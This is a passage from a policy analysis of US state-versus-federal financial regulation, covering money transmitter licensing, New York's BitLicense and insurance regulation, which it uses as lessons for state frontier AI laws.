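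Thousands of people could not use their debit cards, receive their wages or pay rent. Some waited more than eight months for the banks to work out what they were owed, and many never received the full amount. Federal deposit insurance did not help, because it pays only when a bank fails, and these banks had not. The bankruptcy trustee estimated the shortfall at $60 million to $90 million, and American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* puts it at up to $95 million.

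The CFPB has since set aside $46 million for the victims from fines it had collected in other cases, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. That may not be enough, because it falls well short of the trustee's estimate. Fintech Business Weekly points out that $46 million matches the gap in early court filings, which showed about $265 million owed to customers and $219 million in the banks.

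CSBS argues that Synapse's collapse does not count against state licensing, since Synapse had no state licence and federal agencies supervise the banks it worked with. This is true, but firms had turned to partner banks partly because state licences were so expensive. Customers lost their money in the gap between state licensing and federal bank supervision. Two failures are not enough to measure how much safer licensed firms are, and Synapse was handling far more money than Sigue when it collapsed. The two failures do show that an exemption can leave customers without the bond and dedicated reserves that a licence would have required.

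### How the states coordinated

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom state governments appoint to draft laws for all the states, made the first attempt at common rules. It finished a uniform act on money services in 2000. Scott found that twelve states and territories had adopted the act by 2020 but interpreted it differently.

Regulators made more progress with paperwork. In 2008 CSBS launched a licensing website, now called the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, and opened it to money transmitters in 2012. A firm fills in one set of forms there and sends them to every participating state. Each state still sets its own requirements and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

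In February 2018, seven states also began to share the work of reviewing applications. One state checks a firm's business plan, owners' backgrounds, finances and controls against money laundering, and the others rely on its findings. The firm must still meet each state's remaining requirements. By June 2019, 23 states had signed the agreement, according to CSBS's *23 States Join Multistate Licensing Agreement for Financial Services Companies* (2019).

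Examinations had been another burden. GAO heard that as many as 30 state regulators might examine one firm in a single year, while firms in coordinated examinations faced two or three. CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* announced that in 2021 the 78 companies operating in 40 or more states would each have one comprehensive examination. According to CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination*, states completed or scheduled 58 such examinations in a later year, and a state can take part, use the findings or accept the result. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor saw the program as the regulators' admission that fifty separate processes were a problem. The program helps only the largest firms, so a company with licences in 15 states does not qualify.

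The most ambitious step was the Money Transmission Modernization Act of 2021, a model law that many states can enact in the same form. CSBS wrote it with industry representatives. It sets common standards for net worth, bonds and permissible investments, and Wisconsin's formulas come from that state's version of the act. CSBS (2026) reported on November 17 that 31 states had enacted it "in full or in part", and that companies with a licence in at least one of them handled 99% of money transmission.

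The 99% figure measures how far the common standards reach, but it doesn't count the differences that remain between states. A state's rules on net worth and reserves bind the whole company, so a firm licensed in one adopting state must meet the model standards everywhere. It must also meet any different rules in the other states where it is licensed.

It is also hard to tell how many states have really adopted the law. In November 2024 CSBS counted 28 adopters and four partial adopters. Its 2026 total is 31, one fewer than those combined, even though several more states had acted by then, so it must have changed how it counts. CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026) describes the versions from 23 states through 2025 as full, while other states adopted only parts. Utah's 2022 law, for example, changed only the rules on who counts as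 controlling a company.

Even the full versions of the model law differ from state to state. Minnesota, North Dakota and Maine included its section on virtual currency. Nevada and Minnesota have exempted payroll companies, while Nebraska exempts only small ones that meet certain conditions. In 2026 Michigan legislators introduced two bills, one covering payroll companies and the other exempting them. The Mississippi, Colorado and Virginia laws of 2025 all left out one provision of the model, as National Law Review noted. Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) had already concluded that the model law had not made state rules uniform.

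States can also apply identical wording differently. CSBS acknowledges that "uneven adoption and interpretation" lead examiners to apply the law in different ways, and it now issues guidance on disputed points, such as whether a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, counts as a tangible asset when a firm calculates its net worth. Frontier AI developers have so far had to compare three statutes whose wording was mostly copied from one another. The payments record suggests that later amendments and officials' differing interpretations can make such laws diverge.

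### Federal alternatives

Congress has mostly asked the states to fix the problem themselves. In the Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994, it urged them to adopt uniform licensing laws for money transmitters and to develop a model statute. These recommendations had no legal force, and Congress set no penalty for states that ignored them. The Money Remittances Improvement Act of 2014 let FinCEN rely on state examinations to check compliance with federal money laundering rules. That reduced duplication but also made the federal government more dependent on state examiners.

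In July 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks, announced that it would accept charter applications from financial technology firms that took no deposits. A firm with such a charter could have operated nationally without state licences. On the same day, the Treasury published a report that endorsed the charter and urged the states to harmonise their rules for money transmission. If they had not made meaningful progress within three years, the Treasury recommended that Congress encourage more uniformity but leave supervision with the states.

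CSBS and New York's Department of Financial Services sued the OCC, arguing that the National Bank Act lets it charter only firms in the "business of banking", and that a firm without deposits is not in that business. A federal judge dismissed CSBS's suits in 2018 and 2019 because the OCC had not yet granted a charter. New York won its case in 2019, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2021 because the state had not yet suffered any harm. The courts never settled whether the charter was lawful. That uncertainty was probably enough to deter firms, since a company that gave up its state licences would have risked losing the charter later. Scott expected the same legal trouble for the national money transmitter licence that the OCC proposed in 2020.

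The 2021 model law appeared almost exactly when Treasury's three years ended. The threat of federal action may have helped produce it, although CSBS had already begun its modernization program in 2017.

The states' arguments for keeping control go beyond protecting their own authority. Regulators and market participants told GAO that states know their local economies, help start-ups understand the rules before they apply, and respond quickly to complaints. New York, for example, tailored its rules to its own market by creating the BitLicense, a separate licence for virtual currency firms. CSBS adds that state-licensed firms moved $5.5 trillion in 2023 and that the requirement to hold reserves for every customer dollar has prevented runs. It also says states are in practice the frontline supervisors of compliance with federal money laundering rules, because FinCEN and the Internal Revenue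 Service have limited resources for examinations. CSBS represents the regulators who would lose authority, so its general assurances deserve some caution, but its figures on reserves come from the firms' quarterly reports.

The industry complains chiefly about cost and delay. Firms told GAO they objected to repeating the process in each state and to the variation between examiners, but they said little against the reserves or background checks themselves. Either a federal licence or a system in which every state accepted one state's approval would solve that.

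Congress adopted something close to the second idea for stablecoins. The GENIUS Act of 2025 created federal rules for companies that issue payment stablecoins, but it lets smaller issuers remain under a state regulator. Treasury's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) explains that an issuer may choose state regulation if it has no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding and the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then review the state's certification, according to CSBS's *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*.

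Under the GENIUS Act, federal officials decide whether a state's rules are good enough, the reverse of the frontier AI laws, where a state agency judges the federal standard. The state's rules must meet or exceed the federal standards, which limits how far states can compete by loosening their own rules. Alston & Bird (2026) still expect some competition, because a state-approved issuer may be able to operate nationwide and only some of the state's requirements must be identical to the federal ones. CSBS objects that Treasury's test for similarity could leave states too little room to try new approaches.

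The issuers worry more about the states that have not approved them. In its comments on the proposed rule, the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, asked Treasury to stop those states from using their licensing or consumer protection powers to set separate conditions for entry. If Treasury does not, an issuer approved by one state could have to apply state by state, as money transmitters do.

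## New York's BitLicense: what firms did when one state went further

In June 2015 New York created a separate licence, known as the BitLicense, for companies that handle virtual currencies such as Bitcoin. Blockworks calls it the first state framework for crypto. New York required much more of these companies than other states did, and more than a dozen of them stopped serving New Yorkers within weeks.

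### What the licence required

*Part 200. Virtual Currencies*, the New York State Department of Financial Services regulation, covers firms that store, transmit, exchange or issue virtual currency, or that buy and sell it for customers. It applies wherever the firm is based, as long as the business involves New York or someone who lives or does business there. An exchange in Hong Kong with one customer in Brooklyn therefore needs a licence. Programmers who only write and distribute Bitcoin software are exempt.

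Like an ordinary money transmitter licence, the BitLicense involves background checks, capital and a bond or similar security. It then goes further in several ways:

- **Customers' assets.** A money transmitter can back the dollars it owes with Treasury securities. A BitLicense holder that owes a customer ten bitcoins must hold ten bitcoins, and may not lend or pledge them.
- **Capital.** The department sets the amount for each firm according to its risks. There is no formula, so applicants cannot work out in advance how much they must raise.
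- **New products.** A firm needs written approval before it offers New Yorkers a materially new product or materially changes an old one.
- **Security.** A firm must appoint a chief information security officer, hire or assign people to try to break into its systems every year, and check for weaknesses every quarter.
- **Reports.** If one person's trades between virtual currencies exceed $10,000 in a day and federal law does not already require a report, the firm must notify the state within 24 hours.

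The regulation also blocked two of the ways payments firms avoid licensing. A licensed firm cannot do virtual currency business through an unlicensed agent, and the exemption for banks covers only those New York has chartered and approved for this business.

The application fee was $5,000, but legal help cost far more. *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015) reports that the exchange Coinsetter spent nearly $50,000 on its application and that another exchange, Bitstamp, put its own cost at about $100,000. A decade later, Faisal Khan LLC quoted a similar sum, $80,000, for an ordinary New York money transmitter application. The cost of applying therefore probably doesn't explain by itself why the larger firms left, though it could deter the smallest ones. The founder of BitQuick, which left, told SiliconANGLE (2015) that even $5,000 was "a deep expense" for a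 start-up.

### Who stopped serving New Yorkers

ShapeShift, which let people swap one virtual currency for another without opening an account, stopped serving New York about a week after the final rule came out, according to Roberts's *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations* (2015). The BitLicense requires firms to verify their customers' identities, so ShapeShift would have had to change its product as well as apply for a license.

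Firms already doing business in the state had 45 days to apply. Around the August deadline, Roberts counted ten more departures: Bitfinex, BitQuick, BTCGuild, Eobot, Genesis Mining, GoCoin, Kraken, LocalBitcoins, Paxful and Poloniex. SiliconANGLE added Bitcoinpaygate and Coinfloor, and reported that Bitfinex handled almost 20% of Bitcoin trading. CoinDesk's *BitLicense at 5* (2020) put the total at 15.

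In what the press called an exodus, the best-known firms blocked New York customers rather than moving offices. Kraken was based in San Francisco, Bitfinex in Hong Kong and ShapeShift in Denver. Roberts wrote that some companies with headquarters in New York did move out, but did not name them. A firm that moved to New Jersey would still have needed the licence to serve New Yorkers.

Kraken left New York, explaining that the licence "comes at a price that exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents". Coinsetter stayed. Its chief executive disliked the rule but did not want the legal risk of operating without a licence, and thought having one might reassure customers. Most of the best-funded companies, including Coinbase, Circle and itBit, also stayed.

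These choices help explain why New York's rules did not become the national standard, contrary to what the California effect would predict. Unlike a pork producer, an online exchange can easily separate one state's customers from the rest, so it can refuse accounts to New Yorkers and change nothing for anyone else. Even firms that took the licence had to follow some of its rules only in New York. For example, they needed approval to launch new products there, but could launch them in other states first.

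### How long approval took

The regulation gives the department 90 days to decide on an application, but the period starts only when the department considers the application complete, and the department can extend it. According to Orrick's *NYDFS Approves Virtual Currency Firm's Application* (2015), the department granted its first licence to Circle, a payments company, in September 2015 and had received 25 applications by then.

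Thirteen months later, the department had granted two licences and denied four applications. Applicants had withdrawn another four, and 15 were still pending (Fortune, 2016). These also total 25, which suggests that few, if any, new firms had applied in the meantime. Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who introduced the rule, had left just after it took effect, and some of the staff who knew it best soon left too.

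The delays hurt newcomers most. A firm that was already serving New Yorkers and applied on time could carry on unless the department rejected it. Coinbase waited until January 2017 for its licence but could keep serving its New York customers in the meantime. A firm that left in August 2015 gave up that right and would have needed a licence to return.

CoinDesk's *BitLicense Recipients* (2020) lists one BitLicense granted in 2015, one in 2016 and two in 2017. Approvals then sped up, and Bitcoin Magazine counted nine in 2018, though that figure may include trust charters. A trust charter lets a firm do the same business under New York's banking law and also act as a fiduciary, which must put its clients' interests first. By June 2020 the department had approved 19 firms for BitLicenses and six for trust charters.

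The department granted only one BitLicense in 2021. Adrienne Harris, who took over the department around then, told The Block in *DFS chief Adrienne Harris explains how — and why* that approval had taken "up to a couple of years" on average before she arrived. She planned to triple the virtual currency team, and by May 2022 the department had granted three more licences that year. Rockland County Business Journal counted 34 licence holders from 28 separate businesses in March 2024. EconoTimes' *New York License Expands B2C2’s Institutional Crypto Trading* reported another approval in December 2026.

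The department also changed how firms could enter the market. The 2015 regulation allowed the department to grant a conditional licence to an applicant that did not yet meet every requirement, but it had never expressly done so when it proposed a new procedure in 2020. Katten's *Potential Easing of Restrictions for New York Virtual Currency Business Licenses* explains that the proposal would let an applicant rely on an established licensee for capital, systems or staff. PayPal entered this way, with a conditional licence that depended on its partnership with Paxos, a crypto company. Some money transmitters use a similar sponsorship arrangement, but under New York's procedure the newcomer also needs its own licence.

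Other changes made the regime stricter or more expensive. In 2020 the department drew up a list of virtual currencies that licensed firms could offer with less paperwork. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* reports that it later cut the list sharply because of turmoil in the crypto market. MLex's *NY DFS adopts virtual currency assessment regulation* (2023) describes a rule that has made licensees pay for their own supervision since 2023.

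### What other states did

New York's regulators had expected other states to follow. A 2021 opinion piece in CoinDesk called the BitLicense "a failed experiment" and pointed out that after six years no other state had adopted requirements nearly as strict. The piece was written by a critic, but that point is hard to dispute.

In 2023, eight years after New York acted, California passed its Digital Financial Assets Law, which requires a state licence. Illinois followed in 2025 with the Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act, which requires firms to register. New York responded faster on frontier AI, rewriting its law to follow California's within six months.

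Wyoming instead tried to attract crypto companies with a new kind of bank charter. Kraken, which had left New York in 2015, received the first one in September 2020, and Avanti received the second a month later (CoinDesk, 2021). The charter is less strict than the BitLicense in some ways, but not in its rules on customers' money. Banks that hold it may not make loans and must keep 100% of customer deposits in reserve (CoinDesk, 2021).

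The Wyoming charter attracted firms because it gave them the legal status of a bank, which offered a possible way around money transmitter licensing in dozens of states. This was arbitrage between legal categories, one of which Wyoming had created. But New York's exemption covers only banks it has chartered itself, so the Wyoming charter did not open the New York market. The charter also did not guarantee access to the Federal Reserve's payment system. Avanti, now called Custodia, applied for a Federal Reserve account in October 2020, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City turned it down.

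Few firms have taken up Wyoming's digital asset bank charter. Custodia's Caitlin Long said that the state had chartered five such banks and that two had been operating for several years, according to CryptoSlate's *Nebraska joins the digital asset race (but Wyoming laid the tracks)*. Nebraska has since created its own charter.

In October 2026 New York and Wyoming agreed to coordinate their oversight of digital assets. *New York, Wyoming regulators agree to coordinate digital-asset oversight* (2026), a report by Fingerlakes1.com, describes a faster process for a firm that has spent at least three years under one state's supervision and is not facing enforcement action. If the firm plans to do similar business in the other state, that state's regulator will use the existing examination records and aim to decide within six months. Neither state has to accept the other's approval, so eleven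 years after New York introduced the BitLicense, a Wyoming bank still needs New York's permission, though it may get an answer sooner.

### Did the rule drive out innovation?

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, argued in *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation* that a rule meant to foster innovation might be doing the opposite. The departures support part of that claim. New Yorkers lost access to more than a dozen services, and the firms with the most money were best able to stay. Some licensees told CoinDesk that the BitLicense had helped them gain market share and revenue, as one would expect if the rule kept competitors out.

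Kraken and Bitfinex left New York but kept operating elsewhere, so their departures do not show that fewer crypto products were invented. Harris told The Block that almost half of venture capital investment in crypto in 2021 went to companies based in New York. But a company that only writes software can raise money in Manhattan without a BitLicense, so her figure is weak evidence of whether New York customers had a good choice of services.

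Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar built an index of how strictly American states regulated crypto between 2010 and 2022 and compared it with venture capital funding. Stricter regulation was associated with more funding. One possible reason is that investors know little about new crypto firms, and regulation can help them judge which ones are sound.

That finding counts against the idea that strict state rules generally deter investors, but it is weaker evidence about the BitLicense. The index covers many states and many kinds of rule, and states with busy crypto industries may regulate more. New York's rule also binds firms based in other states, which makes comparisons between states harder to interpret. Funding is a poor measure of what customers gained or lost, and the study does not show what New Yorkers paid to trade or which services they missed.

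### Did it protect New Yorkers?

The best-known defence of the BitLicense concerns FTX, a large crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022 without the money to repay its customers. FTX never had a BitLicense, and a Blockworks heading credited the licence with saving New York from FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

This has some merit. The regulation bans firms from lending or otherwise using customers' assets, which is how much of the money at FTX disappeared. But FTX was a fraud, and a ban does not stop a firm willing to lie about breaking it. The licence more plausibly protected New Yorkers by keeping out all unlicensed firms, including ones that survived, such as Kraken. If so, the barrier that kept FTX out was the same one that critics blamed for driving away useful services.

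Customers could also get around the licence. FTX ran a separate exchange for Americans, FTX US. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) relays reports that some American investors still reached the international exchange through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. New Yorkers could have done the same. Without a count of New Yorkers' losses at FTX, nobody can say how many of them the licence protected.

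Licensed firms have a mixed record. The brokerage Genesis Global Trading had held a BitLicense since 2018 and belonged to a group that filed for bankruptcy in January 2023. A year later it agreed to pay $8 million and give up its licence to settle allegations that its controls against money laundering and cyberattacks had failed, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $8 million settlement with Genesis Global Trading* (2024).

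New York's state comptroller also faulted the department's vetting of firms, finding that its information about applicants' backgrounds was patchy, outdated and sometimes missing (CoinDesk, *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller*, 2024). He urged it to complete its examinations on time. The department replied that it had already dealt with these problems by hiring staff and overhauling its policies, and it called the criticism of its oversight "unwarranted" (Accounting Today, *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess*). The audit weakens the defence of the long waits, because an applicant could wait years without getting a thorough review.

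### Pressure on Congress

The BitLicense was still in force in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The 2025 federal stablecoin law covers only part of the business that the BitLicense regulates. Congress has been considering a broader bill on crypto markets. New York Attorney General Letitia James has asked lawmakers to amend the bill so that states keep more power to protect consumers and pursue fraud, according to Law360's *NY AG Says States Must Have Power To Police Crypto, Ethics*.

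## Insurance: how state regulation survived by coordinating

American insurers, like money transmitters, need permission from each state where they sell. But an insurer's home state does one of the largest regulatory jobs, checking whether the company can pay its claims, and the other states usually accept the result. State officials built this system under repeated threats of a federal takeover, and it involves more coordination than anything they have managed for payments or virtual currency.

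### Why federal law gives way

In the 1860s Virginia made out-of-state insurers deposit bonds with the state before their agents could get a licence. Samuel Paul, who represented several New York fire insurers, sold policies without a licence, and Virginia convicted him. He argued that the state was interfering with interstate commerce. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court ruled that an insurance policy was a local contract, not commerce. The ruling left insurance regulation to the states for the next 75 years.

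The Court changed its mind in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). Federal prosecutors had charged nearly 200 fire insurers with fixing prices and organising boycotts in six southern states. The justices held, four to three, that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, so federal antitrust law applied. The decision also exposed state insurance taxes and rules to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

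Congress restored the states' position within a year, in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. The act reverses the usual rule of preemption, so a federal law that does not specifically concern insurance gives way if it would "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law regulating the insurance business. In a 1993 Supreme Court case, a federal statute put the government's claims first when a debtor could not pay everyone, while Ohio law put a failed insurer's policyholders ahead of the government. The Court let Ohio pay the policyholders first. Congress can still override state insurance law, but only with a law that specifically concerns insurance.

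The act also says that Congress's silence does not bar states from regulating or taxing insurance. An insurer therefore cannot bring the kind of dormant Commerce Clause challenge that pork producers brought against California. State AI laws have no such protection from these challenges.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act suspended federal antitrust law for most insurance business until 1948. After that, antitrust law would apply wherever the states did not regulate the business themselves. The states used the time to pass laws on insurance rates. Half a century later, Congress again gave the states a deadline, with a federal rule to take effect if they did not act.

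### What the commissioners' association does

The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which they founded in 1871. Its members are the heads of the insurance departments of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC drafts model laws, runs databases and organises joint work. It does not regulate insurers and has no authority over its members, as GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009) explains. NAIC committees often take months or years to agree on a model law, and each legislature then decides whether to enact it.

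Shared financial reporting spreads faster because insurers have their own reasons to use it. They report their finances each year on forms the NAIC designs. In Texas, adopting a rule can take 8 to 12 months, so new forms used to take effect long after the year's statements were due. According to TALHI's *State Based Insurance Regulation in Texas*, a presentation by the state's life and health insurers, companies followed the new standards anyway. A separate Texas version would presumably have been more work for a national insurer.

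### Accreditation and the home state

States can use common forms and still fail to act on what they contain. Several large insurers became insolvent in the mid-to-late 1980s, and Congress opened an inquiry in May 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Pressure Mounts to Curb Insurance Industry Guard* reported that Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible, held hearings to show that state regulation alone was not enough. His subcommittee's February 1990 report, *Failed Promises*, examined the collapse of insurers such as Mission and Transit Casualty and blamed both weak state supervision and the companies' managers.

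The NAIC responded by inspecting its own members. Its *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) attributes the program to the congressional report *Failed Promises*, but the dates it gives suggest that the inquiry influenced the program before the report did. The NAIC began shaping the program in September 1988 and adopted its standards in June 1989, eight months before the report appeared. It added formal certification in June 1990, four months after the report.

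To become accredited, a state must pass certain solvency laws, examine insurers properly and employ enough qualified staff. Every five years a team of three to eight reviewers reads the state insurance department's files on selected insurers and interviews its staff, usually over three to five days. A committee of regulators from other states, meeting in private, decides whether to accredit the department and can later put it on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation. Between full reviews, the NAIC checks each state every year.

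Accreditation matters because every accredited state's law on financial examinations lets the state accept another department's examination of an insurer instead of doing its own, as long as the other department was accredited at the time. If a state lost its accreditation, the insurers based there could face separate examinations wherever they did business. The NAIC has no power over legislatures, but this risk gives insurers good reason to press their own legislature to pass the laws that accreditation requires.

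As of January 2026, the NAIC had accredited the insurance regulators of all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. It estimates that having regulators rely on one another's examinations saves millions of dollars.

Congress's auditors were not impressed with the program at first. GAO's 1992 testimony, *Insurance Regulation*, credited it with spreading the NAIC's standards but found no proof that accredited departments could regulate effectively, and called the financial standards themselves weak. By then Executive Life, a large insurer that had invested heavily in junk bonds, had also collapsed, during Dingell's hearings. Dingell proposed a federal solvency regulator in 1992, but his bill did not pass.

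### The 1999 threat over agents' licences

Insurance agents also need a personal licence from each state where they sell. An agent who wanted to work in ten states had to send much the same information to ten departments, in ten formats. In the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress told the states to fix this duplication or lose control of agent licensing.

The act would create a National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB) unless at least 29 states and territories adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing rules by November 12, 2002. NARAB would set national standards and override some state licensing laws. This threat was milder than the federal takeover the trade press called it. A lawmaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing described NARAB as a semiautonomous body that state insurance commissioners would manage and supervise.

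The states chose reciprocity, which did not require them to agree on what an agent should know. To qualify, a state had to:

- license an agent from another state who sent a request, a copy of the home-state application, proof of good standing and a fee
- accept the continuing education that the agent's home state required
- impose no other requirement that limited agents because of where they lived
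- offer the same terms to every other state that met these conditions

In 2000 the NAIC wrote a model law containing these terms. By June 2001, 19 months after the federal act, 35 legislatures had passed laws meant to satisfy it and ten more had bills pending (Insurance Journal, *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed*, 2001). An NAIC working group certified 35 states before the deadline (Insurance Journal, 2002), and NARAB never came into being.

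Congress's 1994 request for uniform money transmission laws carried no penalty, and the states responded far more slowly. The lack of a penalty can't explain the whole difference, because agents' licences were an easier subject, since agents don't hold customers' savings. Still, 35 legislatures rarely act on one subject in 19 months, and the deadline is the most likely reason they did.

The threat no longer applied once 29 states had complied. PropertyCasualty360's *CIAB* (2002) reported that the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers, which represents large brokerages, congratulated the states but said the reform was incomplete. By March 2009 the NAIC had certified 47 jurisdictions. The four states it had not certified were California, Florida, New York and Washington, and the first three are among the largest insurance markets in the country. Congress had based its target on the number of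 states rather than the number of customers, so the other states could meet it without these four.

These states had reason to hold back from full reciprocity, which would have meant trusting states that might have missed an applicant's convictions. Only 17 states ran full criminal checks using fingerprints in 2009, and some of those refused to accept licences from states that did not. California gave GAO examples of convictions that applicants had hidden but fingerprints had revealed, including felonies for forgery, grand theft and making a false claim for payment.

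The rules varied even among certified states. Some had a separate licence category for luggage insurance, for example, and renewal periods differed. The NAIC also graded its own members, which gave it little reason to be strict. After it adopted more detailed criteria in 2009, the number of certified jurisdictions fell to 40, according to NAIC's *Producer Licensing* (2025).

Congress created NARAB after all in January 2015, this time as a voluntary clearinghouse. An agent who joined could work in every state with a home-state licence and a criminal background check, but would still pay each state's fee. Eight of the thirteen board seats would go to current or former state commissioners. But the body cannot start work until the Senate confirms its board. President Obama nominated five people in 2016, and the NAIC's account, last updated in February 2025, mentions no confirmed members.

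### One approval for life insurance policies

In most states, a regulator must approve many kinds of policy before an insurer can sell them. For life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care cover, the states have largely pooled this work in an interstate compact, which each state joins by passing the same law. Members set uniform standards together. If the compact's commission approves a new policy, the insurer can sell it in every member state.

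Colorado and Utah were the first states to join the Insurance Compact. According to the compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026), it came into force in 2006 with 27 member states representing 40% of the country's premiums. It had 34 members by March 2009, and Insurance Journal (2013) reported that Montana had become the 43rd. The compact's *2025 Annual Report* lists 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. California, Florida and New York have never joined. South Carolina, a member in 2009, is also not on the list.

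The states outside the compact generally told the industry that their own reviews protected consumers better. Consumer groups told GAO that the commission kept filings secret until it approved them, so outsiders could not object to a harmful policy in time. They were also unsure whether a customer could sue the commission over a bad product. An insurer answered that public filings would expose its designs to competitors.

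The compact has kept most of its members partly by letting them depart from its standards. A state can opt out of a particular standard, and North Dakota has until May 2027 to decide whether to seek an opt-out from those on disability income insurance. In August 2026 members voted to let a state depart from the compact's rules on pricing long-term care insurance by sex if its law and a binding court ruling forbid the practice. Colorado had asked for this exception so that it would not have to opt out. Members approved it over the objection of the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's main trade group, which argued that it would make the rules less uniform.

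Member states also keep their fee revenue, which makes it easier for them to give up paperwork. The commission passed on more than $1.89 million in filing fees to them in the first five months of 2026. States would keep their revenue under NARAB too, because agents would pay every state's fee.

### The campaign for a federal charter

Some insurers wanted to leave the state system altogether. Large life insurers and many national property insurers asked Congress to let them choose between a state and a federal charter, as banks can. The National Insurance Act of 2007, which never became law, would have created a national insurance office, optional federal charters, and a full system of federal supervision.

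State commissioners opposed a national charter, as did independent agents and many smaller insurers. A firm that worked in a few states had little use for one and would have faced competitors that benefited from it. Opponents also warned that insurers would choose the less demanding regulator. The commissioners had their own authority to protect, but they could also point to real differences between states. The NAIC told GAO in 2009 that uniformity might not be appropriate in some areas of insurance regulation.

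Supporters of state regulation and supporters of federal regulation could both cite the near-collapse of American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer, in 2008. AIG's state-regulated life insurers had lent out securities in a way that drained cash from the whole group, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York authorised $22.5 billion to buy mortgage securities connected with that lending. But a federal agency had been supervising AIG's parent company and later admitted making mistakes, which made it hard to argue that federal supervisors would obviously do better.

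The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote financial law but left insurance regulation with the states. It set up a Federal Insurance Office in the Treasury, which gathers information and represents the United States abroad but does not license or supervise insurers. The office can override a state rule only if the rule disadvantages foreign insurers and conflicts with certain international agreements. A council of federal regulators can also put a very large insurer under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to AIG, Prudential and MetLife, but none has been under that supervision since 2018.

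Dodd-Frank did preempt state law on one point. Businesses with unusual risks often buy cover from insurers not licensed in their state, and before the act, several states could tax and regulate the same policy. The act lets only the buyer's home state do so. Health insurance is the large exception to state control because the Affordable Care Act, also passed in 2010, set federal minimum standards for it.

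### Where state rules still differ

| Subject | How states coordinate | Participation | What each state still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Accreditation | All 50 states, D.C. and two territories (2026) | How well it supervises its own insurers |
| Life, annuity, disability income and long-term care policies | Interstate compact | 46 states, D.C. and Puerto Rico (2025) | Whether to opt out of a standard |
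| Agents' licences | Reciprocity | 40 jurisdictions (2011) | Background checks and some licence categories |
| Property and casualty policies and rates | Shared filing system | 52 jurisdictions (2009) | Nearly everything about the review |
| Treatment of customers | Model law | One state (2009) | Nearly everything |

A life insurance policy can mean the same thing after its owner moves from Ohio to Texas. Home and car insurance depends much more on where the customer lives, because weather and earthquake risks vary, and so does state law on who pays for an accident and how much. A car policy has to fit the law of the state where the driver may be sued, so states could not easily use the same policy wording even if every regulator wanted to.

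For these products, the states have standardised how insurers submit filings but not how regulators decide on them. Insurers made about 7,000 filings through the NAIC's electronic system in 2001 and about 550,000 in 2008, and both insurers and regulators reported fewer errors. But each department still follows its own review procedures, including unwritten ones that insurers call "desk drawer" rules. Insurers told GAO that these slowed approval and raised costs, though they may also help a regulator deal with a local problem.

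States have done least to unify market conduct regulation, which covers how insurers sell policies and treat their customers. In 2004 the NAIC and a group of state legislators wrote a model law for it. Five years later only one state had passed it, because the others thought it would restrict how they regulated their own markets. By then 29 states had committed to collecting common data on insurers' behaviour, but they had not agreed on what to collect or whether to publish it.

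Solvency regulation probably developed differently from market conduct regulation for two reasons. First, an insurer has one balance sheet, so regulators learn little from a second examination, whereas a claims office may treat customers well in one state and badly in another. Second, only the solvency system had a penalty for states that stayed out. In 2009, the NAIC was considering an accreditation program for market conduct but had not finished it.

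### A test of home-state supervision

Uniform solvency standards do not ensure uniform supervision, as a 2026 dispute showed. Delaware Life Insurance Company had told regulators that about 3% of its investments, roughly $1.4 billion, involved parties connected to owner Mark Walter's other businesses. *Walter fallout tests state annuity regulators* (Cohen, 2026) gives the corrected figure as more than $17 billion, or at least 39%. Across Delaware Life and a second Walter insurer, the undisclosed amount exceeded $20 billion.

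Such lending is legal, but the insurer must disclose it. According to Claims Journal's *Probe of Mark Walter's Insurers Spotlights Gaps in Regulatory Patchwork* (2026), the two companies disclosed the loans only after the Justice Department subpoenaed them. Walter and the companies deny wrongdoing, and as of November 2026 investigators had not accused them of any. Nobody had reported a loss to policyholders.

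Both insurers are based in Delaware, which the NAIC has accredited. Its department oversees about $1.2 billion in life insurance premiums per staff member, more than any other state's. Every state that relied on Delaware's supervision was also relying on the 3% figure. Deferring to the home state avoids the expense of repeated examinations, but it also removes the chance that another department will catch what the first one missed.

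Connecticut has had a more serious problem with one of its own insurers, PHL Variable Insurance Company. A private equity firm restructured the company's finances with regulators' approval, and the company later turned out to have a shortfall of several billion dollars.

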